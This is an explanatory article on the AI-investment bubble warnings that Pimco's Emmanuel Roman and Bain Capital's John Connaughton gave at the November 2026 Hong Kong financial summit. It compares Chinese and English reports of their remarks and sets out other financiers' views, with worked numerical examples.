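# The AI bubble warnings from the heads of Pimco and Bain Capital in Hong Kong, November 2026

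## What was the Hong Kong summit, and what was happening to AI investment?

On 3 November 2026 the heads of two large American investment firms warned a conference in Hong Kong about the money flowing into artificial intelligence (AI). Emmanuel Roman, chief executive of the bond manager Pimco, said that AI financing would at some point become too much and something would break. John Connaughton, chairman of the private equity firm Bain Capital, said that some bubbles in AI would eventually burst. A bubble is a rise in prices well beyond what the assets' future earnings can justify, usually followed by a sharp fall. At the time, the major technology companies were on course to spend more than $730 billion on AI in a single year, and investors had been selling technology shares for weeks.

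### The summit

The conference was the fifth Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank, has held it every November since 2022. In *2025 Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit* (2025), a preview of the fourth edition, the HKMA called the summit its flagship financial event. After that edition, the HKMA (2025) described it as a forum where financial leaders share insights and learn from one another. The guests come from banks, securities firms, insurers, asset owners, asset managers, hedge funds, and private equity and venture capital firms.

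The summit also promotes Hong Kong. The first edition took place weeks after the city dropped hotel quarantine for travellers, and its highlights film, on the HKMA's page for the series, *Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit*, is titled "Hong Kong is Back". In 2026 mainland officials again used the summit to promise support for the city's markets. 刘 and 郑 (2026), in *综述：国际金融界人士认为香港作为国际金融中心持续闪耀*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that a deputy governor of China's central bank spoke of Hong Kong's role in trading the renminbi offshore, and that a vice-chairman of the securities regulator backed more listings in the city by mainland companies.

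Attendance has shrunk since 2023, but the guests have become more senior. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from the HKMA's page, and the 2026 figures come from the Hong Kong government news service's *投資峰會匯聚國際金融領袖* (2026).

| Year | Dates | Leaders attending | Group chairs or chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1–3 November | over 200 | more than 40 |
| 2023 | 6–8 November | over 350 | more than 90 |
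| 2024 | 18–20 November | over 350 | over 100 |
| 2025 | 3–5 November | around 300 | more than 100 |
| 2026 | 2–4 November | 280 | about 120 |

A slightly higher total for 2026, of more than 300 people over the three days, appeared after the close in now Finance's *投資峰會丨為期三天峰會吸引逾300位與會者* (2026).

The event follows nearly the same format each year, with a dinner, then the main summit, then a forum for investors. The 2026 dinner was on Monday 2 November at The Henderson, an office tower in the business district, and included a panel on AI and robotics. Neil Shen, who founded the venture capital firm once known as Sequoia China, questioned a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company and Yang Zhilin, founder of the AI developer Moonshot AI, according to now Finance's *國際金融領袖投資峰會歡迎晚宴 科技為善專題對談* (2026).

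The main summit and the two warnings both came on Tuesday 3 November. China's vice premier He Lifeng opened the summit by video link, and panels then discussed the mainland's financial development, the world economy and ways of investing. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Summit Draws About 280 Finance Leaders Before Investor Forum* (2026) gives the theme in English as "Rethinking the Playbook". Eddie Yue, who heads the HKMA, explained in his opening remarks that people who rethink their rules have a better chance of avoiding harm, or at least reducing it. According to now Finance's *【領袖峰會】余偉文：峰會讓各界深入思考如何應對未來風險* (2026), he listed changes in trade policy, more wars and fast-moving technology among the strains on a financial system that he still considered resilient. Wednesday's forum, "Conversations with Global Investors", was by invitation only. The HKMA ran it with the Securities and Futures Commission,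 which regulates the city's markets, and the Hong Kong Academy of Finance.

AI was on the programme in earlier years too, though mostly as a tool for financial firms. The 2024 summit had a session on AI and digitalisation as the future of finance, and the 2025 forum had one on AI and digital transformation. By 2026 the guests were also discussing AI as something they had to pay for. Two days before the main summit, Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, predicted in *兩國際金融盛事明日同步展開* (Chan, 2026) that the race for computing power, and the investment behind it, would be a focus of the talks.

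Chan told reporters that day that his guests liked AI's long-term potential but asked whether such huge outlays would produce real returns. He added that geopolitics, government debt and a persistently high cost of capital were changing the investment market, so investors had to look at a company's competitive strength and could not rely on cheap financing alone. He also said his guests were optimistic about Hong Kong, as a host would be expected to say. His remark about returns deserves more weight because it did not help promote the city.

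### The two speakers and their firms

Pimco (Pacific Investment Management Company) is a Californian firm owned by the German insurer Allianz. Roman has run it since 2016 and previously led Man Group, a hedge fund company in London. Pimco invests mainly in bonds for pension funds, insurers and private savers. A corporate bond is a tradable loan to a company, which pays interest and repays the loan on a set date.

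A bondholder can lose much more from a borrower's failure than it can gain from its success. A $100 bond at 6% interest pays $6 a year and returns the $100 at maturity, however well the company does. If the company fails and its creditors recover 40 cents on the dollar, the bondholder loses $60, as much as ten such bonds earn in a year. A firm like Pimco therefore cares less about how large AI becomes than about whether each borrower can pay.

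Bain Capital is a private equity firm based in Boston. Partners of the consultancy Bain & Company founded it in 1984, but the two are separate businesses. Bain Capital raises money from pension funds, endowments and other large investors, buys companies, usually partly with borrowed money, and tries to sell them at a profit some years later. Its results depend heavily on valuation, the total price investors put on a company, which they often state as a multiple of its sales or profits.

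Suppose a private equity firm buys a company with a yearly profit of $100 million for 12 times that profit, or $1.2 billion, and borrows half the price. Five years later the profit is the same, but buyers now pay only eight times profit, so the company sells for $800 million. After repaying the lenders their $600 million, the firm has $200 million left of the $600 million it put in. It lost two-thirds of its money because it paid too much at the start, even though the company never failed and no lender lost anything.

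The two firms' businesses overlap, since Pimco also makes private loans and Bain Capital has a lending business, but the difference between them still helps in understanding the two warnings. Roman was talking about financing and described the danger that lenders face. Connaughton described bubbles in prices, which mainly endanger owners. Either man could be right without the other. An AI company's shares can halve, for example, while it keeps paying its bondholders in full.

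### How a company pays for a data centre

Most of the money in the AI boom goes to capital spending, which is spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres, chips and power supply. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing on the largest scale. The rating agency S&P counts six of them in the United States: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Oracle, Meta and SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI.

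One of these companies might pay for a $10 billion data centre with $4 billion in cash from its existing business, $1 billion from selling new shares, and $5 billion in debt. The debt could include $3 billion in corporate bonds and $2 billion in private credit, which means loans that investment funds and insurers make directly, outside banks and public bond markets. At 6% interest, the debt would cost $300 million a year.

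Whether that is safe depends on what the data centre earns. Lenders look at interest cover, which is a borrower's operating profit divided by the interest it owes. If the site makes an operating profit of $900 million, its cover is 3, and profit could fall by two-thirds before it no longer covered the interest. If demand is weak and profit is only $240 million, cover is 0.8, and the company has to find the missing $60 million elsewhere. A hyperscaler can usually take it from its other businesses, but a young company with one product may have none.

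In October 2026, S&P expected the six hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow until at least 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after its capital spending, so together they were spending more than their businesses brought in and had to cover the gap with savings, new shares or debt.

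In the weeks around the summit, companies were raising outside money by selling both shares and bonds. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, told the audience in Hong Kong that Meta, Google and Oracle were issuing shares, and that SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic were going public through initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. Alphabet put €6 billion of bonds on sale on 2 November, the evening of the summit's dinner.

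The week before, Blackstone had agreed to provide $63 billion of financing, together with Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, to buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. The deal is roughly nine times the size of Alphabet's bond sale. It also carries a different risk for lenders, because repayment presumably depends largely on what Anthropic can earn from AI, whereas Alphabet can repay its bonds from its advertising business.

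### The market on 3 November

Technology shares had been under pressure worldwide for several weeks. AsiaOne attributed the latest selling to growing concern about AI spending, with the combined total for 2026 now set to exceed $730 billion, up from about $700 billion. The new figure is a full-year projection made with two months left, and the article does not list the companies it covers. The $700 billion is most likely an earlier projection for the same year. If so, companies had raised their planned spending by about 4%, to an average of $2 billion a day.

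In a summary published the same day, EconoTimes reported that AI capital spending at large technology firms was falling, contradicting accounts that it was still rising. A rise is more credible, because Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had all signalled to investors that their AI spending would not slow.

Many American stocks had fallen much further than the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Ted Pick, chief executive of the bank Morgan Stanley, said at the summit that he saw early signs of the US market edging close to a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent high. He said most stocks in the major indices were down by nearly 10%. According to EconoTimes, the S&P 500 was only about 3% below its peak, even though about 60% of its members were in a bear market, which usually means a fall of 20% or more.

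The S&P 500 weights companies by their market value, so it can hold steady while most of its stocks fall. If an index had one company worth $60 billion and forty worth $1 billion each, a 20% fall in all the small companies would erase $8 billion. If the large company gained $5 billion in the same weeks, the whole index would drop by only 3%. Pick's figure and the one in EconoTimes are still hard to reconcile, since a market in which 60% of stocks have fallen by a fifth is much weaker than the one he described. Both figures point to a broad decline that was largely hidden in the headline index.

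The selling had started to affect companies that wanted to raise money. *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI's Price Tag*, an undated article in The Information, reports that anxiety about the stock market delayed several medium-sized IPOs. It also describes a widening gap between the financial views of investors in New York and technologists in California.

Technology companies in the Asia-Pacific region raised $125.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, up from $36 billion a year earlier. Chipmakers led the fundraising, including China's CXMT, whose IPO raised $9.8 billion. Hong Kong, the summit's host, was also benefiting from the boom. Chan reported that the city's goods exports in September were 64.9% higher than a year before, the fastest growth for any month in over 40 years, and that exports of office machines and data-processing equipment had risen by 183.7%. He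 attributed much of the demand to worldwide investment in AI.

### A month earlier in Singapore

The closest precedent for the mood in Hong Kong was in Singapore on 7 October 2026, when the Milken Institute Asia Summit and the Forbes Global CEO Conference were both under way there. *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, said investors and policymakers had become more cautious about AI. They had once worried mainly about inflated valuations, but by October they also worried that the massive spending might never pay off and about dangers from the technology itself.

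A good deal of the discussion was about those dangers. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, called loss of control over AI agents a real threat and said that states and other groups might use AI to build chemical or biological weapons. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, who chairs the Indian drug company Biocon, said bioterrorism was the true existential threat. The heads of the leading American AI laboratories had jointly called for slower development the month before, and Anthropic was planning to warn buyers of its shares that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity.

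Opinion outside the summit was more divided. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told BNN Bloomberg that he did not see a bubble yet because AI models were already good enough to drive real economic activity.

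## What did Roman and Connaughton say, and how was it reported?

Roman gave his warning on the morning of 3 November, on a panel with Jon Gray of Blackstone. He estimated that AI companies would need about $10 trillion in financing over five years. Much of the reporting on him and Connaughton was in Chinese, so English versions of their remarks have often been translated back from Chinese. A Chinese reporter in Hong Kong quoted five of Roman's words in the original English.

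### Roman's remarks in order

The news portal Sina Finance (新浪财经, 2026) published a two-sentence news flash by 10:10 that morning. It reported that Roman expected AI-related demand for debt to reach $10 trillion within five years, and quoted him in Chinese as adding that at some point the debt would become too large.

Two hours later, the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026), which reported Roman's estimate that the AI industry would have to raise about $2 trillion a year for capital spending, or $10 trillion over five years. The article then compares this with a US bond market of about $12 trillion. The Chinese wording attributes the $2 trillion estimate to Roman but doesn't make clear whether he or a journalist made the comparison. It was probably Roman, since a bond manager would naturally measure new borrowing against the market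 he works in.

Caixin, a Chinese business publisher with a reporter at the summit, published a longer quotation in the early afternoon. 财新网's *华尔街资管巨头：AI融资或走向过量 警惕转折下行* (2026) gives Roman's words in Chinese, with two fragments of the English in brackets. Translated back into English, his words were that there would always come a point when it was excessive ("too much"), and that by then some things would no longer hold ("going to break").

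The financial site JRJ (金融界) reported in *华尔街巨头激辩AI泡沫，融资热潮暗藏多重风险！* (2026) that Roman found the speed of AI investment astonishing and warned that some financing arrangements might be hard to sustain once the market turned down. He named a further rise in US interest rates, an escalation of war in the Middle East and a financial crisis in the eurozone as possible triggers for a market correction. JRJ paraphrased all of these remarks.

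In Caixin's quotation, the remark about breaking follows the one about excess. Sina Finance's quotation opens with "But" and comes straight after the $10 trillion figure, so the figure very likely came before the warning. The triggers fit best after the remark about breaking, because they explain what could cause it, though JRJ does not report when in the discussion they came up.

Roman also called AI financing deals attractive that morning and said he expected more of them for his firm. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions him only in its last line, which gives this comment.

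The favourable comment and the warning are more compatible than they seem. When many companies want to borrow at once, lenders can charge more. Raising the interest rate on a $1 billion loan from 5% to 7% earns the lender an extra $20 million a year. Heavy borrowing can therefore make each new deal more attractive to Pimco while making the total debt more dangerous. Pimco's own trades were similarly mixed. 杨, citing Bloomberg, reported in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌* that the firm had halved two large AI bond holdings and skipped several deals, but had also taken $4 billion of a SpaceX financing.

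### What did he think would break, and when?

In his quoted remarks, Roman does not say what would break. The Chinese phrase in Caixin means "some things", which could include lenders, borrowers, share prices or the whole boom. JRJ's narrower paraphrase gives the most plausible answer, which is that some of the financing arrangements behind AI investment would break.

An arrangement can become hard to sustain without an outright default. A borrower might have to ask its lenders for more time, or fail to find a new loan when an old one falls due. A lender that promised money in stages might refuse to pay the later installments. In these accounts, Roman did not predict that AI would fail as a technology or that most AI companies would go bankrupt.

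The paraphrase also describes a sequence in which one of the triggers makes the market fall and some of the financing then fails. The triggers come from outside the AI industry, so on this account AI companies could do everything they had promised and still have some of their loans go bad. The quotation in Caixin puts more emphasis on the amount of financing, with something breaking once there is too much. The two versions are compatible if heavy borrowing makes companies less able to survive a shock.

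Roman gave no date more precise than "at some point" in his quoted remarks, but the reports around them suggest different timings. According to Caixin's photo caption, he feared that AI financing was already moving towards excess. TMTPost's headline ties the excess to the $10 trillion, which suggests it would come at the end of the five years. He gave no threshold in the quoted remarks either, so he might have thought that $6 trillion was too much, or that $10 trillion would be safe if interest rates fell.

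In JRJ's account, "too much" means that AI financing would eventually exceed what capital markets could reasonably bear. The limit is therefore how much lenders and investors can fund, rather than how much the technology can earn. JRJ's wording is a paraphrase, so it may be a journalist's explanation of the original English phrase.

### Is the $10 trillion all debt?

The reports differ on what the $10 trillion consists of. Sina Finance called it demand for debt. Caixin, TMTPost and JRJ used *rongzi*, a Chinese word for raising money, whether by borrowing or by selling shares.

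The difference could be large. In the earlier data-centre example, the company raises $5 of debt for every $1 of new shares. If AI companies raise outside money at that ratio and the $10 trillion is all financing, about $8.3 trillion of it is debt and $1.7 trillion is shares. If the $10 trillion is all debt, they would also have to sell $2 trillion of shares.

The quotations do not settle the matter, because the translators gave the sentence different subjects. In Sina Finance's version the debt becomes too large, and in TMTPost's the scale of the financing does. Caixin's sentence has no subject, which is normal in Chinese. Roman may have said only "it", leaving the translators to supply a noun.

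It is safest to treat Roman's figure as $10 trillion of financing, most of it debt. Pimco is mainly a lender, and a comparison with the bond market makes most sense for borrowing. Some of the financing could be equity, since Gray was talking about share sales at the same event. He expected demand for AI to bring more of them worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone's Jon Gray Expects AI Demand to Spur More Tech Fundraising* (2026), which was published that morning and based on a Reuters report.

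Roman's figure of about $10 trillion was the total that companies would raise over five years. TMTPost's headline is also ambiguous on this point, because it said financing may "increase to" that amount, which could mean the amount outstanding at the end of the five years, including what companies already owed at the start. The estimate of $2 trillion a year rules out that reading, as do the reports by Caixin, which called the sum new financing, and JRJ, which called it cumulative.

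Roman's $10 trillion figure, as reported, does not separate new borrowing from the replacement of old debt. If it includes replacements, the debt of AI companies would grow by less than $10 trillion. For example, a company that sells $1 billion of three-year bonds in the first year and replaces them with another $1 billion of bonds in the fourth has raised $2 billion but owes only $1 billion.

At $2 trillion a year, the sum is about 2.7 times the $730 billion that the big technology companies were on course to spend in 2026. It is also larger than the rating agency S&P's October forecast, reported by AsiaOne, that the six American hyperscalers would spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and other AI-related assets between 2025 and 2030. Roman's figure covers only money they raise, while S&P's also includes what they spend from their own cash.

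Part of the gap probably comes from which companies are counted. Caixin described Roman's figure as worldwide, so it could include Chinese companies, AI developers such as Anthropic, and firms that build data centres to rent out. Roman may also have been estimating the industry's total spending, which he or reporters called financing. According to JRJ, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley told the summit that AI-related capital spending could reach $10 trillion to $15 trillion, and the low end of that range equals Roman's figure. If Roman did mean spending, companies could pay part of the $10 trillion from their own profits and would need less from lenders.

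### What is the $12 trillion?

TMTPost's figure of $12 trillion for the US bond market is too low, because the market is about four times that size. US government bonds alone come to more than twice $12 trillion, and the market also includes mortgage bonds and the bonds of states and cities. American corporate bonds do total roughly $12 trillion, so Roman was almost certainly referring to the corporate bond market. He may have left out the word "corporate", or it may have been lost when a reporter wrote the remark down or when someone translated it.

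The missing word changes how alarming the comparison is, because AI financing of $2 trillion a year equals about a sixth of all US corporate bonds but only about 4% of the whole US bond market. Over five years, the $10 trillion would equal 83% of the corporate bonds now outstanding and about a fifth of the whole market.

Even with the right market, the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. The $12 trillion is all the corporate bonds that investors hold at one time, while the $2 trillion is new money each year. Some of that new money would go into shares, bank loans and private credit, and some would come from markets outside the United States. Roman's comparison shows that AI would be a very big new borrower, but not that it would take up a sixth of the bond market every year.

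### What did Connaughton say?

Connaughton's remarks come from JRJ, which paraphrased them in two Chinese sentences without quoting him. He believed there were bubbles in AI that might eventually burst. He added that some AI companies' valuations were already very high, and that the real question was whether those companies could produce investment returns to match.

The "might" in Connaughton's remark corresponds to *keneng* ("may" or "possibly") in JRJ's Chinese text, so the text doesn't support reporting the remark as a firm prediction that the bubbles will burst. Connaughton could have hedged, or a translator could have added the word out of caution.

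Chinese nouns also have no plural form, so JRJ's sentence could mean that AI contains one bubble or several. The next sentence refers to the valuations of some AI companies, which suggests that he meant several bubbles, in particular companies or parts of the industry, rather than one covering all of AI.

His two sentences are in some tension, because he cannot yet know that the prices are a bubble if it is still an open question whether returns will match valuations. Most likely, he expected some of the highly valued companies to succeed and others to fail, without knowing which. For example, investors might value ten AI companies at $50 billion each, or $500 billion in all. If seven become worthless and the other three grow to $200 billion each, the group is worth $600 billion. Investors who owned all ten would have made money, although seven of the ten valuations collapsed.

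On this reading, Connaughton could be right about bubbles even if AI proved to be a good investment overall. In JRJ's account, he gave no figure for an excessive valuation, named no company and set no date. His remark is therefore harder to test than Roman's, which included a sum of money and some possible triggers.

### How did the reports differ?

The accounts of Roman's remarks differ in both form and content. All the reports are from 3 November, and times are local to Hong Kong.

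| Report | Time | What the $10 trillion is | Roman's main point | Form of his words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sina Finance | 10:10 | Demand for debt | The debt will become too large | Quotation in Chinese |
| TMTPost | 12:14 | Financing for capital spending | The sum will become too large | Short quotation in Chinese |
| JRJ | 14:11 | Cumulative financing | Some deals may not survive a downturn | Paraphrase in Chinese |
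| Caixin | 14:37 | New financing worldwide | Financing will become too much and things will break | Quotation in Chinese with five English words |
| AsiaOne | 16:08 | No figure | AI deals are attractive, with more to come | Paraphrase in English |

Caixin is the best source for Roman's wording, because its reporter was in Hong Kong and included some of the original English. JRJ's report is more detailed but secondhand. It credits its text to Jin10, a Chinese financial news service, and does not say where Jin10 got the material.

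The material in JRJ's article probably came from Bloomberg. On the same day, the Ukrainian technology site Internetua published *Волатильність проти перспектив* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report on how Wall Street's chief executives and big money managers had debated the risks of AI. The summary and JRJ's article share so many details that coincidence is unlikely. Both describe a split between optimistic bankers and cautious money managers, and both give the estimate of $10 trillion to $15 trillion for AI spending. Both also mention that too many investors had crowded into the same trades, that the big technology companies had moved to a business model with much heavier capital spending, and that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, had entered a correction.

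If that is right, Bloomberg reported Connaughton's English remarks, Jin10 put that report into Chinese, and JRJ took it from Jin10. The emphasis could have changed at any stage. Where JRJ and Internetua agree, they would count as one source, since both would depend on the same report. Caixin's report is separate evidence. It gives the $10 trillion figure in a paraphrase of Roman and quotes him warning of excess.

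Reuters differed from JRJ and Internetua on who was worried. Its clearest warning of a fall in AI shares came from a banker, Daniel Pinto of JPMorgan, who thought there could be a correction in the sector. It mentioned Roman only as a buyer of AI deals and did not mention Connaughton. JRJ and Internetua reported warnings from the money managers and optimism from the bankers. Someone who read only the Reuters report could have thought Roman was one of the optimists. That report was also widely republished, including by Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a Saudi-owned newspaper, which used the same headline as AsiaOne.

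The outlets differed more in emphasis than on the facts, since most of the guests combined hopes for AI with some worry about the market. Caixin's headline was about AI financing possibly heading towards excess. Reuters led with technology companies' need to raise more capital and put the risk of a correction second. In South Korea, *월가 수장들, 기업 실적·AI 수요에 기대..."아시아 투자 기회 주목"* (예, 2026) led with Wall Street leaders' confidence in company earnings and demand for AI, and their interest in investing in Asia. The article's summary also mentions their wariness about the market, but as a qualification.

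### Did either man say "bubble"?

Connaughton probably used the word "bubble". JRJ attributes the Chinese word for it, *paomo*, directly to him, and his remark would have little content without it. But the sentence is a paraphrase, so he could have used another expression, such as "froth", that a translator rendered as *paomo*.

The word "bubble" does not appear in the quotations from Roman in Caixin, TMTPost and Sina Finance, or in JRJ's paraphrase of his remarks. He talked about the amount of financing, and none of these accounts reports him saying that AI share prices were too high.

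JRJ's article nevertheless connects Roman with bubbles. Its headline describes a fierce debate among Wall Street giants over the "AI bubble". Soon after the paragraph on Roman, the article says that Connaughton "likewise" believed there were bubbles in AI, so a reader would naturally conclude that Roman had said the same thing.

Internetua went further in its summary and attributed the word to investors in general. It reported that they warned a market bubble could form and a fall would inevitably follow. But Connaughton reportedly thought that the bubbles already existed and, in JRJ's version, only that they might burst.

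## Did the other financiers at the summit agree?

Most of the other financiers agreed with part of what Roman and Connaughton said. Several thought investors expected too much from AI too soon. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, one of the most confident speakers, accepted that the financing of some AI projects might not last. In the published accounts, none of them dismissed the technology or predicted when a fall would come.

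The press described a split between cautious asset managers, who invest other people's money, and confident bankers. Most speakers fit that pattern, but a banker gave one of the clearest warnings and an asset manager was among the strongest believers in the boom.

| Speaker | Firm | Main point about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny Johnson | Franklin Templeton (asset manager) | Technology companies now need far more capital |
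| Jody Jonsson | Capital Group (asset manager) | Customers are adopting AI more slowly than AI companies expect |
| Howard Marks | Oaktree (asset manager) | Too many investors have made the same bet |
| Daniel Pinto | JPMorgan (bank) | Share prices assume growth that is too steep |
| Peng Zhao | Citadel Securities (trading firm) | Nobody can know how much revenue AI will bring in |
| David Solomon | Goldman Sachs (bank) | Computing is scarce, and good companies can still raise money |
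| Ted Pick | Morgan Stanley (bank) | AI is the biggest advance since the internet and is still at an early stage |
| Jon Gray | Blackstone (asset manager) | Demand for computing runs well ahead of supply |

JRJ paraphrased Johnson's and Jonsson's remarks in Chinese, as it did Connaughton's. AsiaOne quoted Pinto, Zhao, Solomon and Gray in English. According to a photo caption in the report by 예, Solomon and Pick appeared together in a session on the market outlook, hosted by an official from the HKMA office that invests the city's reserves.

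### Did anyone doubt the technology?

Pick said the AI industry was only in the second inning of a nine-inning game, the Chinese financial news service Zhongxin Jingwei (中新经纬) reported in *美股是否会迎来更大范围调整，华尔街大佬最新发声* (2026). Solomon told the same session he was extremely excited about the next five to ten years, when he expected companies to use AI to become more productive. Gray thought underestimating those gains was a risk for investors.

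The cautious speakers did not contradict this. Pinto called himself bullish on AI. The summary of Marks's memo to Oaktree's clients, *A Layman Thinks About AI*, describes the technology as deeply consequential, highly unpredictable and too important for investors to ignore.

Zhao came closest to expressing doubt. He told the summit that people's ability to know what AI would do, and what revenue it could bring in, was "very, very limited" because they had never seen anything like it. He thought investors had suddenly realised how little they could know about the technology while huge sums were at stake, but he did not think they had turned against it.

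That kind of uncertainty can produce large price swings without any bad news about AI. Suppose a share will be worth $300 if AI brings in large revenues and $20 if it doesn't. An investor who thinks the two outcomes equally likely would pay up to $160. If the investor's estimate of the chance of success drops from 50% to 40%, the share is worth $132 to them, a fall of 17.5%.

Solomon expected much of AI's future value to come from applications, the products that companies build on AI models, according to JRJ's *摩根士丹利CEO：未来十年AI领域资本支出或达10万亿-15万亿美元* (2026), which draws on an article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But he said it was hard to predict what those applications would look like in three to ten years. Someone who owns a data centre today can't be sure of a share in that value, so Solomon's confidence in the technology is compatible with Connaughton's view that some AI companies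 cost too much.

### Were AI shares too expensive?

Pinto believed that the revenue and profits of AI companies would grow along a "positive, slow curve", while their share prices were based on faster growth. He concluded that the AI sector could have a correction, and that other companies whose high valuations depended on AI could come under pressure as the industry lowered its expectations.

A small change in expected growth can justify a large fall in price. If a company earns $1 billion a year and its profit grows by 40% a year, it will earn about $5.4 billion after five years and be worth about $108 billion at 20 times profit. If profit grows by 25% a year instead, it will earn about $3.1 billion and be worth about $61 billion at the same multiple. Investors who paid a price based on 40% growth would then have paid far too much, even though profit had tripled.

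Marks was worried instead that AI had become a crowded trade, in which a large share of investors hold the same assets for the same reason. If they change their minds together, few buyers are left and prices can drop quickly. He thought the recent fall in technology shares was making investors reconsider risks they had stopped noticing.

Marks had developed the argument on Bloomberg Television on 2 November, the day before the main summit. *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reported that he doubted whether the usual method of valuing a company worked for businesses such as Anthropic. Investors commonly estimate a company's earnings five years ahead and work out what those earnings are worth today, but AI changes too fast for a reliable estimate.

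Duprey added an example of why a share may still be no bargain after its price falls. In the example, a share costs $100 and investors expect the company to earn $5 per share in five years, so the price is 20 times expected earnings. If the price falls 20% to $80 but a more careful estimate puts earnings at only $3, the share has become more expensive relative to expected earnings, at 26.7 times.

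Marks, a leading sceptic, was not forecasting a crash. In October he said that AI was not yet a classic bubble, because investors were still worrying about one, as 黃偉柏 reported for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. In Sina Finance's Chinese version of his 2 November interview, he called the new caution "very healthy". Two of the most confident speakers used almost the same words. Gray described some scepticism as healthy, and Pick said the same of periodic market corrections.

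Solomon said ten companies accounted for 65% of earnings growth across the S&P 500. He considered that concentration a greater concern than the falls Pick had described, though he did not argue that shares were cheap. If the index's combined profits rose by $200 billion, for example, those ten companies would supply $130 billion of the increase and the other 490 or so would supply $70 billion. If growth at the ten halved, growth for the whole index would fall by about a third. Many of the largest American companies are also the biggest spenders on AI, so a disappointment in AI would affect even people who own only a broad index fund.

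### How soon would the spending pay off?

Jonsson thought AI companies' expectations for how fast customers would adopt the technology, and how much they would pay, did not match what was happening in practice. But Gray called the demand for computing power "pretty extraordinary" and said this gave him a lot of comfort. Solomon agreed that computing was scarce and thought the large cloud companies' returns on it were very attractive in the short term.

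These claims concern different customers, so they could both be true. Gray and Solomon were talking about demand for computing, much of which comes from AI developers, while Jonsson was talking about the businesses and consumers who pay for the finished products. An AI developer might receive $3 billion from its customers and $7 billion from investors, and spend all $10 billion on computing. The owner of the data centres would see $10 billion of demand, although final customers had paid for only $3 billion of it.

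Strong demand for computing is therefore good evidence that new data centres will soon find tenants, but weaker evidence that those tenants can pay for many years, because that depends on the sales that Jonsson doubted. Gray's argument would be stronger with figures for how much of the demand comes from developers whose customers cover the cost, but he gave none in the reported remarks.

A delay can be expensive even if the customers eventually arrive. The $10 billion data centre described earlier carried $5 billion of debt at 6% interest. If demand came three years late, the owner would pay $900 million in interest while waiting, and the chips would be three years older by then. Owners of railways and telephone networks can wait longer, because tracks and cables stay useful for decades.

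Solomon accepted much of Jonsson's point. He said technology often develops faster than companies and people can adapt, which is a reason to expect slow adoption. Pick likewise warned that the technology could run ahead of or behind schedule. They differed from Jonsson mainly in how long they were prepared to wait.

Marks was less sure that the money would come back. In the television interview, he described AI as largely an arms race, according to quotations reposted by the blogger Alex Mark (2026) in *Oaktree co-chair Howard Marks says Big Tech's $7 trillion AI spending plan*. Asked whether $7 trillion of investment could earn an attractive return, he answered "who knows". In an arms race, each company spends partly because its rivals do and may keep spending even when it doubts the return, so its plans to keep investing are poor evidence that the investment will pay off.

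### Would the financing hold?

Johnson's warning was the closest to Roman's. She saw signs that the AI investment cycle had gone too far. She pointed out that the big technology companies used to need little capital and had plenty of cash, but now have to spend enormous amounts on data centres and equipment.

Suppose a software company takes in $40 billion in cash from its operations and spends $10 billion on equipment, leaving free cash flow of $30 billion. Some years later it takes in $50 billion but spends $60 billion on AI equipment, so its free cash flow is minus $10 billion. If it writes off that equipment over five years, that also takes $12 billion off its reported profit each year.

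S&P's forecast of negative free cash flow for the hyperscalers supports Johnson's description, though it does not show whether the spending was wise. Electricity companies also need a great deal of capital, and many have borrowed safely for generations, but they generally have steadier customers than an AI company and equipment that lasts much longer.

In response to the worry about financing, Solomon said that good companies with "good stories" could still raise money at reasonable valuations because the world's markets are so large. He put the value of publicly traded shares at $160 trillion, described government and other bond markets as even larger, and said that investors held tens of trillions of dollars in cash and similar assets.

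Solomon's $160 trillion is the market value of shares that people already own, not money available to invest in new companies. To buy a new share, an investor has to use cash, save more or sell something else. The cash holdings are more relevant, but their owners may want to keep that money safe. Solomon showed that the money exists, but not that its owners will lend it to AI companies.

Solomon and Gray also expected some trouble. Solomon said things would go wrong and some investors would pick badly and lose money, so investors should spread their risks. Gray thought the rising cost of capital and some of the current scepticism would slow investment without changing its direction.

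Pick went further, describing AI financing as a complicated web in which AI developers, chipmakers, builders and energy suppliers depend on one another. He said some projects had poor capital structures and might not last. A capital structure is the mix of debt and shares that pays for a project. One with $9 of debt for every $1 of shares is fragile, because a 10% loss wipes out the shareholders' investment and any further loss falls on the lenders.

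This is very close to Roman's warning that some financing arrangements might not survive a downturn. Pick also named a jump in energy prices caused by geopolitics as the biggest danger to the stock market, which resembles Roman's fear of a wider war in the Middle East. Pick treated the failures as an ordinary part of innovation, while Roman thought the total would at some point become too much. But Pick shared some of that concern, warning that AI's need for money could crowd out good companies in other industries.

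### Over how many years did Pick expect $10 trillion to $15 trillion?

Reports of Pick's forecast for AI capital spending differ on the period it covers. 新浪网's *大摩：AI是自互联网以来科技进步之最 未来十年AI资本开支或高达15万亿美元* (2026) gives about $1 trillion a year and a total of $10 trillion to $15 trillion over the next seven to twelve years. Zhongxin Jingwei, JRJ and a second 新浪网 article, *大摩CEO：未来十年AI资本支出或高达15万亿美元！* (2026), give the same total over ten years.

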